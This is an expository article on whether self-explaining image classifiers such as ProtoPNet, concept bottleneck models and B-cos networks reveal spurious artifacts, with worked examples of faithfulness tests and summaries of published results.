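# Testing whether self-explaining vision networks reveal the spurious artifacts they rely on

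## Self-explaining networks and spurious artifacts

A self-explaining network is an image classifier whose architecture produces an explanation as part of computing each prediction. Some designs match regions of the image with similar patches from training photographs, while others list named attributes with a score for each. Researchers call these networks inherently interpretable or interpretable by design, and recommend them for settings such as medicine, where someone has to decide whether to act on the prediction.

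If every stop sign in a set of training photographs has a square yellow sticker and no other sign does, a classifier can label all the photographs correctly by detecting yellow squares, without learning the octagon or the lettering. A classifier that does this will fail on a stop sign without the sticker. The sticker is a spurious artifact, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the class. If the classifier relies on the sticker, its explanation should show the sticker. This property is called faithfulness (how far an explanation reflects what the network used), and it is distinct from plausibility (how far the explanation convinces a person).

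### From image to prediction

A classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to bring its outputs on a set of labelled images close to the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on labelled images held back from training. Nothing in this procedure depends on why an image has its label, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the training error. If the held-back images contain the same pattern, the accuracy check will not expose it.

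The first and largest part of the network is the backbone, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. In the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the backbone reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. The later layers receive only this grid.

People cannot interpret the numbers in the grid, so for an ordinary network, developers use a separate method to compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to audit image classifiers. The method starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until every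 pixel has a share. The pixel shares add up to the score and form a heatmap when laid over the image as colours. Some other post-hoc methods fit a simpler model to the network's inputs and outputs without using its interior.

In a self-explaining network, the explanation consists of quantities that the network computes while making its prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups these networks by whether their explanations consist of functions, concepts, prototypes, rules or attributions to parts of the input.

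### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that post-hoc explanation is the wrong tool for decisions on bail, parole or medical treatment. Her first argument was that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the black-box model completely could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

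An explainer can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she had worked with, so an explainer could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race even though the model never used race.

She also faults heatmaps for marking a place in the image without showing what the network does with it. She showed two attention maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same.

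Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She also conjectures that finite data usually admit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one. For images, she points to prototype networks, which at the time of writing came close to the accuracy of the black-box networks they were derived from.

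The argument shows that a post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful, but it does less to show that a built-in explanation is faithful. The built-in explanation is obviously faithful in a three-line rule list, because a person can check the whole model. A vision network still has a backbone with millions of weights in front of the part that a person can inspect, and Rudin grants that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. The faithfulness of such a network's explanations therefore has to be measured. Rudin expected interpretable models to expose spurious artifacts. In one of her examples, Zech and colleagues noticed that their x-ray network was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and had no medical content. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, the problem would never have gone unnoticed.

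### The main families

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, where each variable has a fixed coefficient and anyone can read off what it adds to the result. They replaced the variables with concepts computed from the image, and let the coefficients change from one image to the next:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

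Here x is the image, hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is the relevance of that concept for this image. The explanation is the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), and the number of concepts, k, should be small enough for a person to take in. A deep network computes the relevances. Without constraints, this network would make the whole model about as opaque as any other deep network, so the training objective includes a penalty that keeps the relevances nearly constant between neighbouring images. Experts can supply the concepts, or the network can learn them. If they are learned, the training images that score highest on a concept illustrate it. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens.

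Prototype networks compare new images with stored examples. Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, each a feature vector taken from a patch of a training image. The network compares every prototype with every position in the new image's feature grid and keeps the highest similarity as that prototype's similarity score. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. A user sees the matching region of the new image next to the training patch, hence the paper's title, "This Looks Like That". Chen and colleagues distinguish their design from post-hoc methods by arguing that the network uses these explanations during classification.

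*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that first predict concepts people have named, then predict the class from those concepts alone. The concepts were ten clinical signs for knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 112 attributes for photographs of birds, such as wing colour. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) illustrates the same two stages with streaks in a skin lesion as a concept and melanoma as the label. The training images need concept labels, which take effort to produce, but a user can then correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. These models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays. On the birds, the best of them misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore held for the x-rays but fell a little short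 for the birds.

In the last family, the output can be divided exactly among pixels or patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019) presented BagNet in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. It collects evidence from small patches, ignoring their arrangement, so a user can work out what each patch contributed. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it placed the right class among its five best guesses for 87.6% of the images in ImageNet, a large photographic benchmark. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced B-cos networks, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended them to newer architectures in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. For any given image, a B-cos network is equivalent to a single linear transform of the pixels, and each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in that transform. Networks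 with the common ReLU activation can be rewritten in a similar way, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, but their weights do not in general line up with patterns in the input as B-cos weights do.

An exact split of the class score is only limited evidence of which parts of the image the network relied on. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and then mixes information between them in each layer. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a design for medical images, divides the class prediction over the patch vectors of the last layer, after the mixing, and can map the evidence back to the image only approximately. The network in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides the class score over parts of the object. The terms sum exactly to the score, but the paper acknowledges that this would be true of any network with a linear last layer.

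### Clever Hans artifacts and backdoor triggers

Around 1900, a horse named Hans caused a scientific sensation because he seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells how careful examination revealed that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. By analogy, a Clever Hans artifact is a spurious artifact that occurs in correctly labelled images of one class, so the network can use it as a shortcut.

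The standard example of a spurious artifact comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs gathered automatically from Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright watermark. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) puts the share at 15 to 20%, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the mark in about one fifth of the horse pictures. One classifier in their audit relied on it. When they cut the mark out of a horse picture, the evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

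That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique. A deep neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and cutting out the mark left its decision virtually unchanged, so a network does not necessarily learn an artifact that is present in its data. But the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the developers had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they looked through its heatmaps by hand and found it only when they clustered the heatmaps by computer. Watermarks have also misled a different kind of model, a detector trained to tell horse pictures from ImageNet photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that the detector's heatmaps highlighted the watermark in some cases.

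A backdoor trigger is a pattern that someone adds to training images while deliberately changing their labels, so that the network learns to give the wrong class when the pattern appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on a detector for US traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training data with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a user who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it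 a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The same yellow square can play either part, depending on the labels. On stop signs that keep the label "stop", it is a Clever Hans artifact: it helps the network to the right answer, and the error comes when the square is missing. On stop signs relabelled as speed limits it is a backdoor trigger, and the error comes when the square is there. The two also differ in intent. Clever Hans artifacts get into real data by accident, usually through the way in which someone collected the images, whereas a backdoor requires an adversary. (Researchers do plant Clever Hans artifacts on purpose, but they do it to imitate the accident under controlled conditions.)

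A driving network that relies on a spurious artifact could send a car through an intersection where it should have stopped. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest x-rays instead of the state of the lungs. Such a model can misdiagnose patients when used at another hospital.

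### Finding the artifact and removing it

Self-explaining networks seem to offer a remedy for reliance on spurious artifacts. Before testing ProtoPNet, Gautam and colleagues reason that if the network has learned an artifact, at least one prototype of the affected class must reflect it, and a person who spots that prototype can delete it. Koh and colleagues describe a similar repair for a single image. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an imaging artifact for a bone spur can correct the value of the bone spur concept, and the prediction changes accordingly.

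A self-explaining network can reveal its reliance on an artifact only if the artifact is visible in the explanation. If a concept bottleneck model's list of concepts doesn't include "sticker", a sticker can affect the prediction only by changing the scores of other concepts. This can happen even when concept accuracy is high, because, as Koh and colleagues note, a model can reach high accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation images share them. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's design, the relevances θᵢ(x) depend on the whole image, so an artifact could shift the weights of unrelated concepts, although the stability penalty limits how much.

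Deleting one part of the explanation must also remove the network's dependence on the artifact, which won't happen if many parts carry the same information. *BadNets* is somewhat encouraging here, because it reports three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network that appeared to respond only to the trigger. However, these neurons were found by comparing activations on images with and without the trigger, which requires already knowing what the trigger is.

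## What a faithful explanation is and how removal tests measure it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation's faithfulness separately from its plausibility. They wrote about language processing, but the distinction does not depend on text.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose a network recognises trams in street photographs entirely by the overhead wires. An explanation that highlights the tram's headlights and route number is plausible, because people recognise trams roughly that way, but it is unfaithful, because the network would give the same answer if someone painted over the front of the tram. An explanation that highlights the thin wires in the sky is faithful, but a user might mistake it for a software fault.

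An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows what the model based it on. The danger is especially great for people looking for spurious artifacts. A faithful explanation of a network that relies on an artifact will usually look odd, so people who choose between explanations by how sensible they look will tend to pick an unfaithful one.

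For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe the problem for images in *RISE*. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, a test that scores heatmaps on how well they stay inside a box around the car will give a lower score to the heatmap that shows the road.

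Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

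They want self-explaining models tested the same way as post-hoc methods. Their cautionary example is attention, the weights that many language models assign to the words of their input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Tests that remove part of the image

If an explanation correctly identifies the part of an image that the network used, removing that part should change the prediction. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) reports an early test of this on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The experimenters replaced pixels one after another with random colours. The class score fell faster when they started with the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest than when they went in random order or started with the lowest-ranked pixels.

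Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into two measures, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter ranks the pixels by the heatmap, then repeatedly sets the highest-ranked remaining pixels to a constant value and records the network's probability for the originally predicted class, until no pixels are left. This gives a curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good heatmap makes the curve drop sharply, so a smaller area under it is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, and a larger area under the curve is better.

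The relevance ordering test is similar to insertion. *ProtoVAE* (2022), which introduces a self-explaining network with prototypes, starts from a random image, adds the real image's pixels step by step, most relevant first, and tracks the predicted class probability. It then repeats the procedure with the pixels in random order. This baseline is necessary because the probability eventually rises in any order, so a heatmap does better than chance only if it makes the probability rise sooner. *ProtoVAE* reports a better result on this test for its own heatmaps than for ProtoPNet's.

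The same paper also uses a removal test to check a stage inside the network. It masks the half of the pixels that a prototype's heatmap marks as least active, then measures that prototype's similarity score again. If the heatmap is right, the score should hardly change.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, but many explanations also score how relevant each feature is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested these scores by obscuring features, measuring how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlating the drops with the scores. A Pearson correlation is high when larger scores go with proportionally larger drops, while a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores with the order of the drops.

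The model-randomisation test changes the network instead of the image. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and computes the explanation again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanation should look different. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned and may only trace the edges in the image. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

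### A worked example

Suppose a network gives a photograph a "stop sign" score of 10, and its explanation divides the score among three parts of the sign. An experimenter removes one part at a time, leaving the others in place, and records how much the score drops.

| Part | Contribution in the explanation | Drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Octagonal outline | 5 | 4 |
| Lettering | 3 | 1 |
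| Yellow sticker | 2 | 5 |

Both columns add up to 10, so checking that the contributions sum to the score would not expose the problem, but comparing the rankings does. Ranking the parts by contribution gives 1, 2, 3, while ranking them by drop gives 2, 3, 1, so the rank correlation is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation is about −0.05, which means the contributions have almost no linear relation to the drops.

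Deletion leads to a similar conclusion, assuming that the effects of the parts add up. If the experimenter removes the parts in the explanation's order, the score goes from 10 to 6, 5 and 0, an average of 5.25. The best order starts with the sticker and gives 10, 5, 1 and 0, an average of 4. The average over all possible orders is 5, so the explanation does slightly worse than chance. It also does slightly worse than chance on insertion, where its order averages 4.75, compared with 6 for the best order and 5 for chance. To learn that the network relies on the sticker, the user has to look at the individual drops, because neither average shows it.

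The arithmetic would fail if the parts interacted. Suppose either the outline or the lettering alone is enough for the network's prediction. Removing just one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Jacovi and Goldberg call the premise that parts contribute independently the linearity assumption. They find that all tests that erase part of the input rely on it, but say they do not necessarily endorse it.

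### Images with holes in them

The main weakness of removal tests is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. When the score drops, the test cannot distinguish between a network that has lost evidence it was using and one that is responding erratically to a strange picture.

The replacement can even add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon with high confidence. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. They found blurring useless for deletion, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value. These choices are sensible, but they make the result depend partly on what the experimenter uses as the replacement.

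One remedy is to include images with holes in the network's training. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a benchmark called ROAR, in which the experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, retrains the network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The explanation passes if accuracy drops quickly as more pixels are removed. But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. If the original network relies only on the sticker, a faithful explanation highlights only the sticker. Once the stickers are gone from the training images, the retrained network can learn to use the octagon instead and be just as accurate. The explanation would then score poorly, even though it was faithful to the original network.

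Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see an advantage for self-explaining networks in removal tests, because an experimenter can switch off a concept directly without blacking out any pixels. This avoids creating an unnatural image, but it tests only the last step of the computation. If the relevances stay fixed, setting concept i to zero must lower the class score by θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x), whatever in the image activated the concept, because that is how the network computes the score. Planted artifacts make it possible to test the whole computation without an unnatural image, because the version without the artifact is an ordinary photograph.

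### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the quality of the intervention part of the definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, and the paper presents the group's own language model, Steerling-8B. Under their definition, an explanation is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, ξ, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement. For every intervention in the set,

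|actual change in the output − change predicted from the explanation| ≤ ξ

The second is validity, which requires that the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce. Steerling-8B learns to fill in words hidden by a mask marker, so a sentence with a masked word is a normal input for it. A change to an internal concept is valid when it keeps the concept's value within the range that occurs in practice.

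In the stop-sign example, the explanation is off from the actual drops by 1, 2 and 3, so it meets the agreement condition only for a user who accepts errors as large as 3 on a score of 10. If the experimenter removed the parts by blanking them out, and the network had trained only on whole photographs, the explanation would fail the validity condition no matter how much error the user accepted.

The tolerance partly meets what Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for. They argued that a yes-or-no standard is unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always be wrong for some inputs. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input, and to work out when that is enough for practical use.

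Madsen and colleagues proposed their definition for language models and designed their own model to satisfy it. An image classifier would need comparable training, for instance on photographs with randomly blanked patches, before the usual deletion test became valid in their sense. Their two conditions also do not guarantee that a person will understand the explanation correctly. They give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the concept, even though the label is incomplete.

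### Why the tests disagree

Even with a valid way of removing features, two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four input features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on three published criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the contributions in the explanation and the actual drops. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

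| Contributions in the explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. The first reproduces every single-feature drop exactly but ranks last on the other two criteria because the features interact. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, but removing both causes a drop of 19 of the 20 points.

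To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three components. The first is the set of altered inputs that the test compares with the original. The second is the rule for assessing each comparison, which might favor a large drop in one test and a small drop in another. The third is the method for combining the assessments into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion test. The scheme covers only tests that keep the model fixed, so it excludes tests that retrain it.

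They argue that this kind of explanation is ambiguous. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. On this view, none of the criteria is correct in general, and an evaluator has to justify the choice of criterion by what the explanation is for.

Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they turn down, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by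 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use was mistaken, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

A search for artifacts can go wrong in the same way. If the outline and lettering of a stop sign are enough to keep the prediction at "stop", an explanation that lists only those two can pass a sufficiency test while omitting a sticker that contributes half the score. To find such artifacts, the evaluator also needs to remove features the explanation omits.

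### Explanations unrelated to the decision

In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme failure in self-explaining networks for graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In these networks, an extractor selects a small part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier then predicts the label from that part alone, which seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

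The guarantee fails because the extractor has access to the whole graph. In the paper's example, every graph contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only needs to learn that violet means yes and green means no. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a node that occurs in every graph and carries no information about the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published architectures can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations of this kind.

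They then trained three architectures on four datasets to produce irrelevant explanations of their choosing, such as background pixels for handwritten digits or punctuation for sentences. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with normal training. The networks' explanations closely matched the chosen ones in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset.

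These networks gave the researchers explanations they knew to be false, which they could use to test the faithfulness metrics themselves. The seven existing metrics they tried had uneven results. One of them, which keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph, rejected 99% of the false explanations for digits and for molecules, but at most 3% for the coloured nodes and at most 14% for sentences. The paper's abstract is right to say only that most metrics can fail, because on the digits three of the seven rejected over 90% of the false explanations for every architecture.

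The coloured nodes show how a metric can miss the problem. Suppose the explanation is the green node, and a test deletes everything else. The extractor now counts zero red and zero blue nodes, a tie, and selects green again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues propose a metric that keeps the explanation and tries many different selections from the rest of the graph. Eventually a selection has more blue nodes than red, so the extractor switches to violet and the prediction changes. This metric rejected 94 to 100% of the false explanations for digits and molecules, and about 50 to 62% for the other two datasets. Like other removal tests, it may reject a faithful explanation because a partial graph is unfamiliar to the network. It also cannot detect when an explanation is padded with irrelevant nodes. One architecture, when trained normally on sentences,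 returned the entire graph as its explanation, and the metric rejected none of these explanations.

Such explanations also appeared without any manipulation. After normal training on the digits, one architecture classified 86.8% correctly but highlighted background, and the new metric rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another classified 94.7% correctly and mostly highlighted the digit, and the metric rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Both learned from the same data, so a developer could not have predicted from the task alone which kind of explanation a model would give.

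The paper does not test image classifiers. The digits began as images, but the networks received them as graphs. Its proof covers five graph architectures whose extractor makes a sharp selection, and a prototype network makes no such selection. It remains an open question how often a self-explaining vision network learns such a code in ordinary training, and how often the standard image tests would miss it.

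The reasoning applies to any design in which an early stage processes the whole input and passes on only what the user sees. Concept bottleneck models fit this description, and Azzolin and colleagues cite related failures in them. Prototype networks come close, because a single position in their feature grid tends to draw on large parts of the image, as Gautam and colleagues note. The researchers' method of checking the metrics also applies to these designs. They could show that a metric had missed a false explanation only because they had trained the network themselves and knew the explanation was false.

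## How a prototype network predicts and draws its explanation

To test a prototype network's explanation, an experimenter must know which steps of the computation it shows and which it omits. ProtoPNet is the best network to follow step by step, because its successors keep most of its structure. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes ProtoPNet and two later networks with a single scheme. The scheme starts with the backbone, then goes through the feature grid and the similarity scores to the class.

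### One image through ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues start from a standard convolutional network that has already learned from ImageNet. They add two small layers, the last of which squeezes every feature into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting 7 by 7 grid has 49 positions. A prototype is a vector of the same length as the feature vector at one position, so the network can compare the two number by number. It squares the differences and adds them up, which gives the squared distance, d², and then converts this distance into a similarity:

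similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. The examples below use ε = 0.0001.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and a prototype was (0.8, 0.3). A position with the features (0.7, 0.3) has a squared distance of 0.01, so its similarity is log(1.01 / 0.0101) = log 100, or about 4.6. A position with the features (0, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a similarity of about 0.69. An exact match gives about 9.2, the highest possible value. As the distance grows, the similarity approaches zero but never becomes negative.

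A prototype's similarity score is only the highest of its 49 similarities, so it does not depend on where in the image the best match was or how many other positions matched almost as well.

Suppose a network has two classes with two prototypes each, and receives a photograph of a stop sign.

| Prototype | Smallest d² in the grid | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: lettering | 0.01 | 4.6 |
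| Stop: corner of the octagon | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Speed limit: digits | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Speed limit: corner of the rectangle | 1 | 0.7 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights, the scores are:

stop = 4.6 + 2.4 − 0.5 × (1.1 + 0.7) = 6.1

speed limit = 1.1 + 0.7 − 0.5 × (4.6 + 2.4) = −1.7

The network predicts "stop". A final function turns the scores into probabilities, which gives "stop" more than 99.9%.

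In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype with a similarity score of 6.5 and a wing prototype with a score of 4.4. Good matches like these each add a lot to a class score, but several poor matches can together add more than one good match. If all ten prototypes of a class match at a squared distance of 1, they contribute 6.9 in total, more than a single match at a squared distance of 0.01. A user who looks only at the most similar pair of patches may therefore miss most of the evidence behind a class score.

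### Training in three stages

Chen and colleagues train the backbone's weights, the prototypes and the last layer's weights in three stages, which they can repeat.

In the first stage, they train the backbone and the prototypes together and hold the last layer at its starting weights. The quantity to minimise is

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two costs count. For the cluster cost, they take the smallest squared distance between any position in a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, and average it over all training images. The separation cost does the same with the prototypes of all other classes, but with a minus sign. If the stop-sign photograph above were a training image, it would contribute 0.01 to the first average and −0.5 to the second. Lowering the total therefore pulls at least one position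 in each image towards a prototype of the right class, and pushes every position away from the prototypes of the wrong classes.

Both costs favour features that occur in every image of one class and in no image of the others. The octagon is such a feature, but so is a sticker that appears on every stop sign and nowhere else. The cluster cost requires only one close match per image, so a single sticker prototype could satisfy it for the whole class.

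After this stage, a prototype is a vector that may not match any patch of any photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from the training images of its class, so the user can see which photograph the vector came from. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) object to networks that skip projection. They argue that showing the user the training patch nearest to an unprojected prototype explains little, because that patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype.

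Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, provided that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. With m prototypes per class, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction therefore survives if it leads by at least 2Δ. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class Δ is at least 6.9, and the theorem covers only images on which the correct class leads by about 14 points or more. The proof also assumes that prototypes have no weight for other classes, whereas in the first round of training these weights are still −0.5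 when projection takes place. In practice, developers have to measure accuracy before and after projection.

The third stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning such as "this bird is of one species because it is not of another". If the −0.5 weights in the example became 0 and the other weights stayed at 1, the scores would be 7.0 for "stop" and 1.8 for "speed limit".

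Some of the finished prototypes match background instead of birds. Chen and colleagues can remove many of these automatically, because the training patches nearest to a background prototype usually come from several classes. This method would remove prototypes for sky or foliage that many species share, but it would keep a prototype for a sticker that occurs in only one class.

On cropped bird photographs, adding the prototype layer lowered a backbone's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. With two older backbones, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network.

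### Drawing the heatmap

For each prototype, the network computes a 7 by 7 map of similarities and then takes the maximum. To make a heatmap of where the prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges this map to the size of the image, 224 by 224 pixels. It interpolates 50,176 values from the original 49, which produces smooth transitions between neighbouring positions.

A box then marks the best-matching patch. To picture a prototype itself, Chen and colleagues take the training photograph it came from, run it through the network, enlarge the resulting map and find the pixels with the top 5% of values. There are about 2,500 of these pixels, enough to fill a 50-by-50 square. The smallest rectangle that encloses them all becomes the prototype's picture. If they fall in two separate places, the rectangle also includes everything between them.

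The enlargement assumes that each grid position describes the corresponding 32-by-32-pixel square of the image. It uses the same rule for every backbone, whatever the weights, so Gautam and colleagues call it model-agnostic. They also criticise the heatmaps as coarse and imprecise.

### ProtoTree, PIP-Net and ProtoViT

Later networks change how the matches lead to a class, what a prototype is, or how the network finds and displays a match.

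*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the network sends the image to the right with probability exp(−d), where d is the Euclidean distance from the prototype to the nearest position in the grid. This probability is about 90% at a distance of 0.1 and about 37% at a distance of 1. The remaining probability goes to the left branch, so the absence of a feature can also count as evidence. Each end point of the tree holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is their average, weighted by the probability of reaching each end point. Users can instead follow only the most probable path, with almost no loss of accuracy.

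For 200 bird species, ProtoTree needed about 200 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and the most probable path through its tree had about eight on average. It was more accurate than ProtoPNet (82.2% versus 79.2%), but it also had a larger backbone that had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals. ProtoTree projects its prototypes only once, after training, and this hardly moved them and changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. One prototype showed a green leaf, which the tree used to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, a bird that the training photographs usually show against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues interpret this as a bias revealed by the explanation. The prototype's picture supports their interpretation, but it was produced by the same kind of enlargement as ProtoPNet's heatmaps.

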